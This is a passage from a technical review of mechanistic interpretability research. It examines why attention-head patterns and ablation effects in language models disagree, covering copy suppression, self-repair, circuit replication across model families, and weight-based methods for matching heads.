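Correlates and nulls are also hard to tell apart, because in both cases the heads have the expected pattern and removing them does little. Calling the heads correlates adds the claim that the answer was already available before they acted, and the joint ablation in Pythia casts doubt on the main example.

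### Are all twelve results different?

The paper's main finding is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same leading group "at comparable effect size". Without the effect-size condition, there are many matches. For example, previous-token heads lead in five of the twelve combinations, and Pythia and OLMo have the same leading group in the greater-than and successor tasks.

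One pair of models, OLMo and OLMoE, matches even in proportional effect size, despite their different designs. In variable binding, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 32.0 points from 79.0% in OLMo and by 37.6 points from 91.0% in OLMoE, so each model lost about 41% of its starting accuracy.

Support for the leading groups is also uneven. Four of them did more damage when removed than ten random sets did, by over two standard deviations, although the effect in one of the four, OLMo's greater-than result, was about three prompts. The two successor results are within 1.3 standard deviations of random removal, and Pythia's variable-binding result was compared with only one random draw. The five results led by previous-token heads have no published ten-draw control, including the 82-point loss on IOI, the largest effect in the study. Those five results could therefore reflect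 general damage from removing heads in early layers.

Xu hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models perform tasks like these by building on their previous-token heads, because those heads lead on three of OLMoE's four tasks. On greater-than, they lead the task-specific heads by only seven prompts out of 500, and the task-specific heads have a slightly larger effect on logit difference. Previous-token heads also lead on variable binding in OLMo, which has no experts. The successor task is therefore the main evidence for a difference in design. Xu suggests testing the hypothesis on other mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral.

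The study also tests only one trained copy of each model, so differences between families could be differences between training runs. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random starts. The heads selected for the retrieval task were all in layer 0 in one run and all in layers 5 to 7 in the other five. If copies of the same design can differ this much, one Pythia and one OLMo aren't enough to establish what is typical of their families.

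### General damage

Xu did not test whether removing the name-mover and S-inhibition candidates also hurts performance on an unrelated task, so the damage may not be specific to IOI.

Results on other tasks partly check whether these ablations damage the model in general. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads lowered its score by 82 points on IOI but only 6 on variable binding, and not at all on greater-than. The model can still do some tasks well without these heads, so the IOI loss isn't a general collapse, although the same ablation also lowered the successor score by 28 points. Two of Pythia's five S-inhibition candidates, 8.7 and 12.1, are among the heads whose removal improved variable binding, so at least those two are not needed for every task.

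Other heads appear on several lists. Head 12.8 in OLMo is an induction head and also a candidate for the name-mover, greater-than and variable-binding roles. All three of OLMo's induction heads are among its five greater-than candidates. Removing such a head affects several tasks, so its effect on any one of them is weak evidence that the head has a role specific to that task.

Li and Subramani found similar heads in Llama-3.2-3B when they compared automatically discovered circuits for six tasks, including IOI. The circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the current task, so they might pass an attention-pattern screen for almost any of the tasks. Even removing the components that were in the IOI circuit but not in another task's circuit hurt IOI little more than removing random components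 did, and it hurt the other tasks at least about as much as it hurt IOI.

### The model called GPT-2

Xu writes that GPT-2 small can't do IOI, reporting that it has an accuracy of 13% and prefers the right name on 57% of prompts. This contradicts Wang and colleagues, who found that it prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also reports a higher accuracy than Xu does, at 79.7%.

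The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. The companion paper's list of models describes "GPT-2 124M" as a network with the same dimensions as OpenAI's GPT-2 small, trained on the web collection FineWeb-10B with nanoGPT, an open-source training program. Its weights therefore differ from those of OpenAI's model. Xu used this model in the induction experiments too.

GPT-2 small's IOI heads are the best known of any model's, so running the four screens on it would show how many of the known heads they find and how many others they pick up by mistake. Pythia 160M and 410M, both used in the companion paper, also learn the IOI task, although Xu believed that small models couldn't serve as a check on it.

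The paper also describes name-movers as the primary heads in GPT-2 small and contrasts this with Pythia and OLMo. But that description comes from tracing the circuit, not from comparing ablations. Backup heads compensate when the name-movers are ablated, so the name-movers might not have counted as primary in GPT-2 small either by the standard Xu applies to the larger models.

### A circuit that did replicate

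Xu cites a study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, as earlier evidence that models use different heads for the same task, but that study did not compare circuits across models. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, asked whether methods developed on small models would work on a large one answering multiple-choice questions. They found 32 heads and 13 MLPs that supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Some of these heads attended from the last token to the letter of the correct answer and copied it. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla scored about 25% on choosing the letter, no better than guessing, so they had no working circuit to compare.

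A later study, *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), compared several families and found the same mechanism in each. It made induction harder by giving each token more than one possible successor. The sequences consist of random tokens arranged in fixed blocks, such as "A B C", "B C A" and "C B A", which repeat in random order. After C, the next token is A in the second block but B in the third. An ordinary induction head attends to both earlier successors of C and can't select the correct one.

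The researchers began with three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They scored every head for the induction pattern on repeated random tokens and zeroed those that passed. The two smaller models fell to chance on the harder sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to the successor from the right kind of block over the course of a sequence, while those in earlier layers did not.

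The later heads need information about which block they are in. To find the heads that supply it, Saanum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current block matched the previous one. They called a head a context-matching head if its classifier was more than 85% accurate. Zeroing these heads sharply reduced both the models' accuracy and the induction heads' ability to pick the right successor, while zeroing random heads had much less effect.

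They then repeated the search and the ablation on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four models had induction heads that adapted to the block, as well as context-matching heads whose removal impaired them. The random sets of heads were not matched by layer, so part of the difference could come from which layers the heads are in. Still, the result held in seven models from four developers.

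This is a different kind of success from the one Xu was looking for. The researchers chose the context-matching heads by what their output contains rather than where they attend. They counted the circuit as replicated if each model had some group of heads that performed its function, whether or not those heads shared an attention pattern.

A screen based on attention patterns can miss part of what a head contributes. Head 13.4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B always attends to the previous token, so a screen would label it a previous-token head. In the standard account, removing such a head should stop an induction head from finding successors. When Saanum and colleagues removed it, induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it lost almost all its ability to select those from the right kind of block.

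### Comparing two numbers

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement within one model family and differences outside it. The researchers asked six models questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and each model was right at least 98% of the time. They then swapped the two numbers, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", and restored the original output of one head at a time. A score of 0 means the answer stayed at "No", and 1 means the head fully restored the original preference for "Yes".

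They also checked at which layer the answer first becomes visible. For each layer, they projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varied most and looked at whether the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups.

| Model | Strongest head | Next strongest | Answer visible before the strongest head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | no |
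| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | no |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | no |
| Llama3-8B | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | partly, from layer 18 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads about 60% to 70% of the way through the network seem to write the answer into the residual stream. In Llama and Gemma, the answer is already in the residual stream when the strongest head acts, so that head probably strengthens an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the calculation over more components than Qwen does.

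The scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out. They don't support it for Llama, whose strongest head has more than twice the effect of the next one, a clearer lead than in any of the Qwen models. The only evidence for Llama is therefore the layer at which the answer becomes visible in the two directions with the most variation. Those directions may not be the ones that carry the answer, so a model could represent it in an earlier layer without the test detecting it.

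The Qwen models are also more alike in their single heads than in the connections between them. In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching found that head 20.12 feeds both of the strongest heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. Head 15.9 does the same in Qwen3-1.7B, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15. But in Qwen3-4B, the strongest connection had an effect of only 0.02. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma, because they had found no small group of heads to trace them to. The Llama and Gemma models were also the two largest in the study, so size could explain some of the difference between families.

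## Why do pattern and causal effect come apart?

Many heads in these studies had the expected attention pattern, yet removing them barely changed the answer or even improved it. An attention pattern shows only where a head reads. To affect the answer, the head also has to write something useful, and later parts of the model have to use it. Even then, ablation won't reveal the head's importance if another part of the model takes over its role.

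### Attending without contributing

A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the right answer's logit, leaving aside anything later layers do with that output. Apart from some learned constants, it is

$$\text{DE}_h = \frac{W_U[y] \cdot h}{S}$$

where $h$ is the head's output at the last position, $W_U[y]$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the right answer $y$, and $S$ is the number by which the model's final normalisation divides the stream. If a head attends to "Mary" but its OV circuit produces a vector at right angles to the "Mary" direction, its direct effect is zero. This is probably common. The average head in GPT-2 small has a copy score below 20%, so even with all its attention on a name, it would usually fail to place that name among its top five tokens.

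A head can also write something other than the token it attends to. The induction heads in the IOI circuit attend to "went" but don't make the model output "went". Wang and colleagues tested what these heads and the duplicate-token heads contribute by replacing their outputs with outputs from other sentences. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Changing the position signal had at least 88% of that effect, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%.

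A head may not be reading the token it attends to, because earlier heads can leave information at any position. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about Zambia. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, apparently because the head detects places that don't belong together.

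Some heads have a general attention pattern that the task doesn't use. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, scored the heads of GPT-2 small on the previous-token and induction patterns and considered the top ten for each. The IOI circuit has only two previous-token heads and four induction heads, so at least eight of the top ten previous-token heads and six of the top ten induction heads don't have that role in IOI. They may well matter on other text.

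Finally, the answer may already be in the residual stream when the head acts, as Xu suggests for the name-mover candidates in Pythia 1B. A researcher can check this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream just before the head. If "Mary" already has the highest logit there, the head may have little to add. Removing the head together with the earlier heads shows whether it could have supplied the answer itself.

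### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to "Mary" as a name-mover does, but lowers the logit for "Mary". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Copy Suppression*. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

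In IOI, a copy-suppression head attends to "Mary" because the name-movers have already made "Mary" likely. So the better a model does on IOI, the more the head's attention pattern will resemble a name-mover's.

McDougall's team found this behaviour in the weights. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the head's OV circuit, and for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. When they gave the QK circuit a query that represented the prediction of one token, the best-matching key was that same token in 95.7% of cases.

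To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' logits. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect entirely:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

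Here $D$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the model's normal predictions. This test used ordinary web text, so it covers much more than IOI. It doesn't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly and when weakly.

The same head also lowers the logit of the correct token on repeated random sequences more than any other head in the model. An induction screen based on attention alone could therefore misclassify it as an induction head. The sign of its direct effect would reveal the error, as would a copy score calculated with the sign of the head's output reversed, which is 98% for the negative name-movers and 12% for an average head.

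Copy suppression also occurs in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads whose QK circuits showed it most clearly were among the three that hurt performance on IOI most. The effect was weaker in Pythia.

### How self-repair hides an important head

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Something later in the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this gap:

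$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

The name-movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known example. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase mattered, they removed the name-movers again and held the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the backups' increase, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

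Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

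Rushing and Nanda removed single heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. One of their models was Pythia 1B, which Xu also tested. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. The average effect of ablating a head can therefore be close to zero even when ablation has large effects in opposite directions on individual tokens.

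### Where the compensation comes from

Part of it is arithmetic. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, then with all other components held fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

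With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a divisor ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure directional rather than precise. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream every time, while resample ablation did so 91% of the time.

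Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally suppress the answer. When the name-movers stop predicting "Mary", the copy-suppression heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative name-movers. Some MLP neurons behave similarly. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often restored at least a tenth of that head's direct effect.

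The rest comes from components that do more of the same work. In GPT-2 small, backup heads attend less to a name when the name-movers are copying it, so removing the name-movers lets the backup heads copy it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these three sources in GPT-2 XL. After the researchers ablated ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more.

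Gong's team describes backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. Instead of deleting the component that carries the answer, they weakened its signal in steps and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 components tested followed a sloping straight line, whereas a component that switched on would show a flat line and then a jump. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that could be tested also followed a sloping straight line, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

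Gong's measurements fit this account fairly well. The backups contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more name-movers. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for heads that are always adjusting to what earlier heads write.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that common ablations can do more than remove a signal. Suppose a component has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the component to zero on the true statement pushes it past the value for "false", which corresponds to $\lambda = -2$. The same kind of ablation can therefore be much harsher in one model than in another, which makes effect sizes hard to compare.

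### Exposing a compensated head

The simplest check for compensation is to compare a head's direct effect with its ablation effect. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, something else in the model is compensating for the head's removal. This check works only for heads that act directly on the output. S-inhibition heads act through the name-movers, so they can have almost no direct effect and still be essential.

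A large direct effect can also overstate a head's importance. If a head adds 1.0 to the right logit and a later MLP routinely removes 0.7 of that, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They compared whole layers, so the result doesn't show how often this happens to a particular head. But it suggests that direct effects are less reliable in those five families than in GPT-2, where researchers developed much of the method.

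Joint ablation avoids both problems. Removing the name-movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head alone. If the heads contributed independently, the ratio would be close to 1.

The difficulty is knowing which heads to remove together. Gong and colleagues look for heads that become more important once a chosen group $\mathcal S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } \mathcal S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

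$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the removal changes the model's next-token predictions. With the three name-movers as $\mathcal S$, a documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When heads were ranked by single ablation, this happened 60% of the time, not much better than chance. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the method's result fell from 94% to 40%, so it finds backups for these particular heads, not just generally sensitive heads.

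The evidence on self-repair for copying is mixed. Rushing and Nanda report informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. But in all eight models that Gong's team tested for induction outside the GPT-2 family, the extra induction heads their method selected improved the circuit more than random heads did.

### One head with several jobs

A screen tests a head on one kind of text, while ablation removes everything the head does. Luger and colleagues show how much these can differ, using the early-layer head in Haiku that links the parts of years, the pieces of split words and successive line breaks. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified this head as helping to calculate the length of a line of text. If removing it hurt performance on a task about line lengths, some of the damage could come from the model no longer processing split words properly.

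They checked whether these were separate jobs by plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs along their directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed three clusters. Even so, the description of the head was incomplete. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in their earlier analysis had suggested.

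A head that seems to do different jobs may also be doing only one. Another head in Haiku was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, and the researchers' best guess is that it has a single general job. Similarly, "negative name-mover" and "anti-induction head" both describe what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small does, which is copy suppression.

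The head that detects places that don't belong together did almost perfectly on a narrow test of that rule, but the rule explained only some of what the head did on ordinary text. The test used 185 sentences, each listing five cities as "all cities in" one country when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

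To find out which of a head's jobs matters for a task, a researcher can block only its attention between the relevant tokens, as Crosbie and Shutova did for induction. If performance falls as much as when the whole head is removed, the head's other jobs probably aren't responsible for the drop.

### Changing the IOI prompt

In the standard description, the IOI circuit drops the name that occurs twice. This should fail when an extra remark, such as "Mary was happy", comes just before "John gave a drink to", because both names then occur twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on such prompts and on others in which "Mary" occurs three times, running both the full model and the circuit alone, with everything outside the circuit replaced by averages.

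| Times "Mary" occurs ("John" always occurs twice) | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit still worked where its description predicts failure, and it did better than the full model. Most of its heads also kept their attention patterns, changing by less than 0.05. These results do not strongly support the original roles, because the procedure itself produced much of the stability. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads act only at the second "John". When the researchers averaged out all other connections, they also removed the information that "Mary" was repeated, which left the circuit with only one name to avoid.

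In the full model, several heads, including the name-movers, changed their attention much more. S-inhibition head 8.6 split its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the isolated circuit it attended mostly to "John".

The full model still gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on about 89% of the prompts with both names repeated, so it must do more than avoid repeated names. But repetition does affect its predictions. In Wang and colleagues' version of the test, an extra "Mary" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave "John" the higher probability from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

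Nainani's team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the same heads, with some added connections from the extra names. The heads still matter, but the original account of what they do is too narrow. In a normal IOI sentence, "John" is both the repeated name and the subject of the last clause, so a head that tracks either one would have the same attention pattern. Two models could therefore use different cues and still pass the same screen. Prompts on which the two cues point to different names would distinguish the models.

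### Heads that matter without the pattern

A screen can also miss important heads. Kadem and Zheng describe a study of a translation model with 48 heads, in which removing any one of 17 heads clearly hurt performance. Some of these 17 had patterns that were hard to interpret, while some heads with clear patterns were dispensable. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its users), screened heads with six measures, including how spread out a head's attention was and how much of it went to the user's description of themselves. None of the six flagged head 30.7, which the researchers found only by ablating it.

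Sometimes the head that shows the expected pattern is not the one the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues included head 0.10 among the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. Yamagiwa and colleagues rescored the heads on the pattern and replaced 0.10 with 0.5, which scored highest. A researcher who relied on the score would have ablated 0.5 and might never have tested 0.10.

In other cases, the causal effect is spread across many heads. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines a shortcut in which a model relies on familiar names even after the researchers have swapped them. Ablating any one of the 448 heads changed how often the model took the shortcut by at most 8.8 percentage points. The ten most important heads accounted for 29% of the total effect in favour of the familiar name, and the top twenty for 44%. A screen that picked five heads would have missed most of this effect even if it had picked the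 best five.

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across heads so that no single head's pattern makes sense, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Ablating heads one at a time has small effects both when a function is spread across several heads and when other heads compensate for the ablated one. Ablating the heads together can distinguish these cases. If the joint damage is close to the sum of the single effects, the function is probably spread out. If the joint damage is much larger, the heads probably compensate for one another.

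| Cause | Symptom | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|
| The head writes little towards the answer | Right pattern, but little direct effect or ablation effect | Measure the direct effect and the copy score, then patch the head's paths to later heads |
| The answer is already present | Right pattern, but removing the head alone does little | Apply the logit lens before the head, then remove it together with earlier heads |
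| The head suppresses what it attends to | Removing the head raises the attended token's logit | Check the sign of the direct effect, or reverse the output in the copy score |
| Other components compensate | Large direct effect, small ablation effect | Remove the head and its likely backups together, or hold later components fixed |
| The head has several jobs | Its pattern varies with the text, and removing it hurts unrelated tasks | Examine it on broad text, then block only the attention relevant to the task |
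| The described role is too narrow | The pattern shifts when the prompt changes | Use prompts on which rival descriptions predict different answers |
| The job is spread out or takes another route | Heads that pass the screen explain little of the behaviour | Ablate every head, then remove growing groups and test them on new prompts |

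## Do other ways of matching heads work better?

An attention score doesn't measure what a head writes or whether later layers use it. Researchers have therefore also tried matching heads by their weights, by attention templates learned from data, by the tasks that depend on them, and by their causal effect. A head may have no counterpart for any method to find, so the natural baseline is how well heads correspond between two models that differ only in their random initialization.

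### How well heads match between training runs

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* measured this on 1,210 models. The researchers trained 24 designs with two, four or eight layers 50 times each, and two versions of GPT-2 small's design five times each. They ran the same 100 prompts through every model. For each head $i$ in one run, they compared its attention grids with those of every head in the same layer of another run, kept the best match, and averaged over the other runs:

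$$\text{stability}(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\,\max_j\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_i(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of runs, $n$ counts the other runs and $P$ is the set of prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two grids have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting a head match one in any layer of the other run raised the scores only slightly. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with AdamW, a method that keeps weights from growing too large, raised stability in the deeper models but barely changed how well they predicted text.

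A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads have a counterpart. Attention sinks inflate the score. Two heads that each put 90% of their attention on the first token and the other 10% on different tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even if they have nothing else in common. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle layers do, so almost any head in the same layer can be a good match. Stability may dip in the middle layers partly because the heads there are more distinctive. Subtracting the similarity of an average pair of heads would help show how much of the dip this explains.

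The researchers also removed heads one at a time to check whether the unstable ones mattered less. Within layers, the correlations between a head's stability and its importance were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers the less stable heads mattered more. If this holds in larger models, some of the most important heads will be the hardest to match.

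### Six runs that learned the same task

Xu used ablation to compare six training runs of a model with eight layers of 16 heads each. The training data was short children's stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which each text contains a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code. The model learned to answer the question in all six runs.

Xu found the heads responsible without using their attention patterns, by tracking how varied each head's output was across 2,000 prompts:

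$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the head's outputs, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction. A head that writes the same thing on every prompt scores 1, and a head that retrieves a different code each time scores much higher. In Xu's run with random seed 42, the scores of four heads rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned the task.

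| Run | Heads selected |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

Removing run 42's four heads lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from layer 0 left it at 84.7%. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers, where most of the other runs' selected heads are, left it at 82.6%. Run 42's four heads put between 14% and 27% of their attention on the code, so an attention screen would have found them too.

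Xu then took the numbers of each run's heads and removed the heads with those numbers from the other runs. Xu reports in a caption that this had no effect, but the detailed results for run 271 contradict that. Removing run 271's own heads lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and removing the heads with run 42's numbers lowered it to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both runs use heads 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15.

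But head numbers don't carry over between runs, so removing those four from run 271 is the same as removing an arbitrary four heads from layer 0. The right control would be other sets of four from layer 0, but Xu's control for this run drew only on layers 6 and 7. The repeated numbers in the table could also be coincidence. Given how many heads each run has in layer 7, some number would appear in three or more runs by chance about one time in five.

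The difference in layers is more informative, because layers do have a fixed order. Run 42 performs the task with heads in layer 0 and hardly needs its last two layers, while run 271 relies on heads in those layers. So even when two models share a design, a researcher who looks for a head's counterpart at the same depth could search the wrong end of the model.

Xu's general measure of specialisation adds up this score over training. It missed most of Pythia 410M's induction heads, so it can't replace a pattern score in larger models.

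### Comparing weights directly

Weights don't depend on the choice of prompts, which removes one source of disagreement between pattern scores. The projection kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues applied to attention heads, needs only the weight matrices. Each matrix reads from or writes to a limited set of directions in the residual stream, and the kernel measures how far two such sets overlap:

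$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

$U$ and $U'$ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span the two sets of directions, $m$ is the number of directions in each set, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the sets. In GPT-2 small, $m$ is 64, so identical sets score 64 and random ones score about 5.3. Unlike the measure Wang used to find communities of heads, the kernel ignores the size of the weights, so a few large weights can't dominate the result.

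The kernel recovered some known connections in GPT-2 small, such as those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover 9.6 and to two backup name-movers. To test it more broadly, the researchers ranked pairs of heads by overlap and checked how early the heads with known roles appeared. The kernel scored 0.395 and the older measure 0.265, on a scale where a random ranking would score about 0.25 and a perfect one 1. But the list of 36 known heads included some that the researchers had added because of their attention scores, so the test partly measures agreement with the method the kernel might replace.

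Grouping heads by role worked less well. Comparing matrices of the same type ranked a pair of heads with the same role above a pair with different roles about 81% of the time. But same-role pairs are rare, so most pairs near the top of the ranking still had different roles, and the average precision was only 0.047.

The kernel also can't compare a head in GPT-2 with a head in Pythia. Each model learns its own directions for the residual stream, and the two streams may have different numbers of dimensions. Yamagiwa's team applied the kernel to BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B as well, but only between heads of the same model. A researcher could compare the resulting wiring diagrams, but would still have to decide which head in one diagram corresponds to which in the other.

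The kernel did identify one head that screening for IOI roles would miss, head 4.7 in GPT-2 small. It overlaps with an unusually large number of earlier and later heads, and it attends mostly to its own position. The researchers didn't ablate it. The head may contribute little despite these overlaps, because the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

### Inferring what a head writes from its weights

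The model's vocabulary offers a way around the problem of different coordinates, because two models can share words even when they share no directions. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use it to score what a head's OV circuit does to individual words. They start with a list of word pairs that express a relation, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". For each pair $(s,t)$, they calculate how strongly the head would promote $t$ if it attended to $s$:

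$$M_{s,t} = W_U[t]\cdot W_O W_V\, e_s, \qquad \phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\big[t \in \text{top}_k(M_s)\big]$$

Here $e_s$ is the model's input vector for $s$, $D_R$ is the list of pairs and $M_s$ contains the scores for every word in the vocabulary. $\phi_R$ is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the head's top $k$ words. In most models, $k$ is 10, or 1 for copying. A head counts as having the relation if $\phi_R$ is at least 15%. Reversing the sign of $M$ finds heads that suppress $t$.

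For names, this is close to the copy score from the IOI study, but Elhelo and Geva extended the idea to 20 relations and six models of up to 70 billion parameters. The method doesn't require running any text through the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the name-copying score correlated at 0.95 with the heads' actual outputs on simple prompts, but for some other relations the correlation was below 0.5.

To test the heads causally, they zeroed the highest-scoring ones for each relation, up to 150 in most models, and compared the damage with that from random heads and with the effect on other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

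| Relation | Intact | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Copying words | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |

The first two rows are better evidence of a specific role than most ablations of heads chosen by attention, because performance on other relations didn't fall. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, so they don't control for layer. The groups are also large, and the results don't show how many of their heads matter individually.

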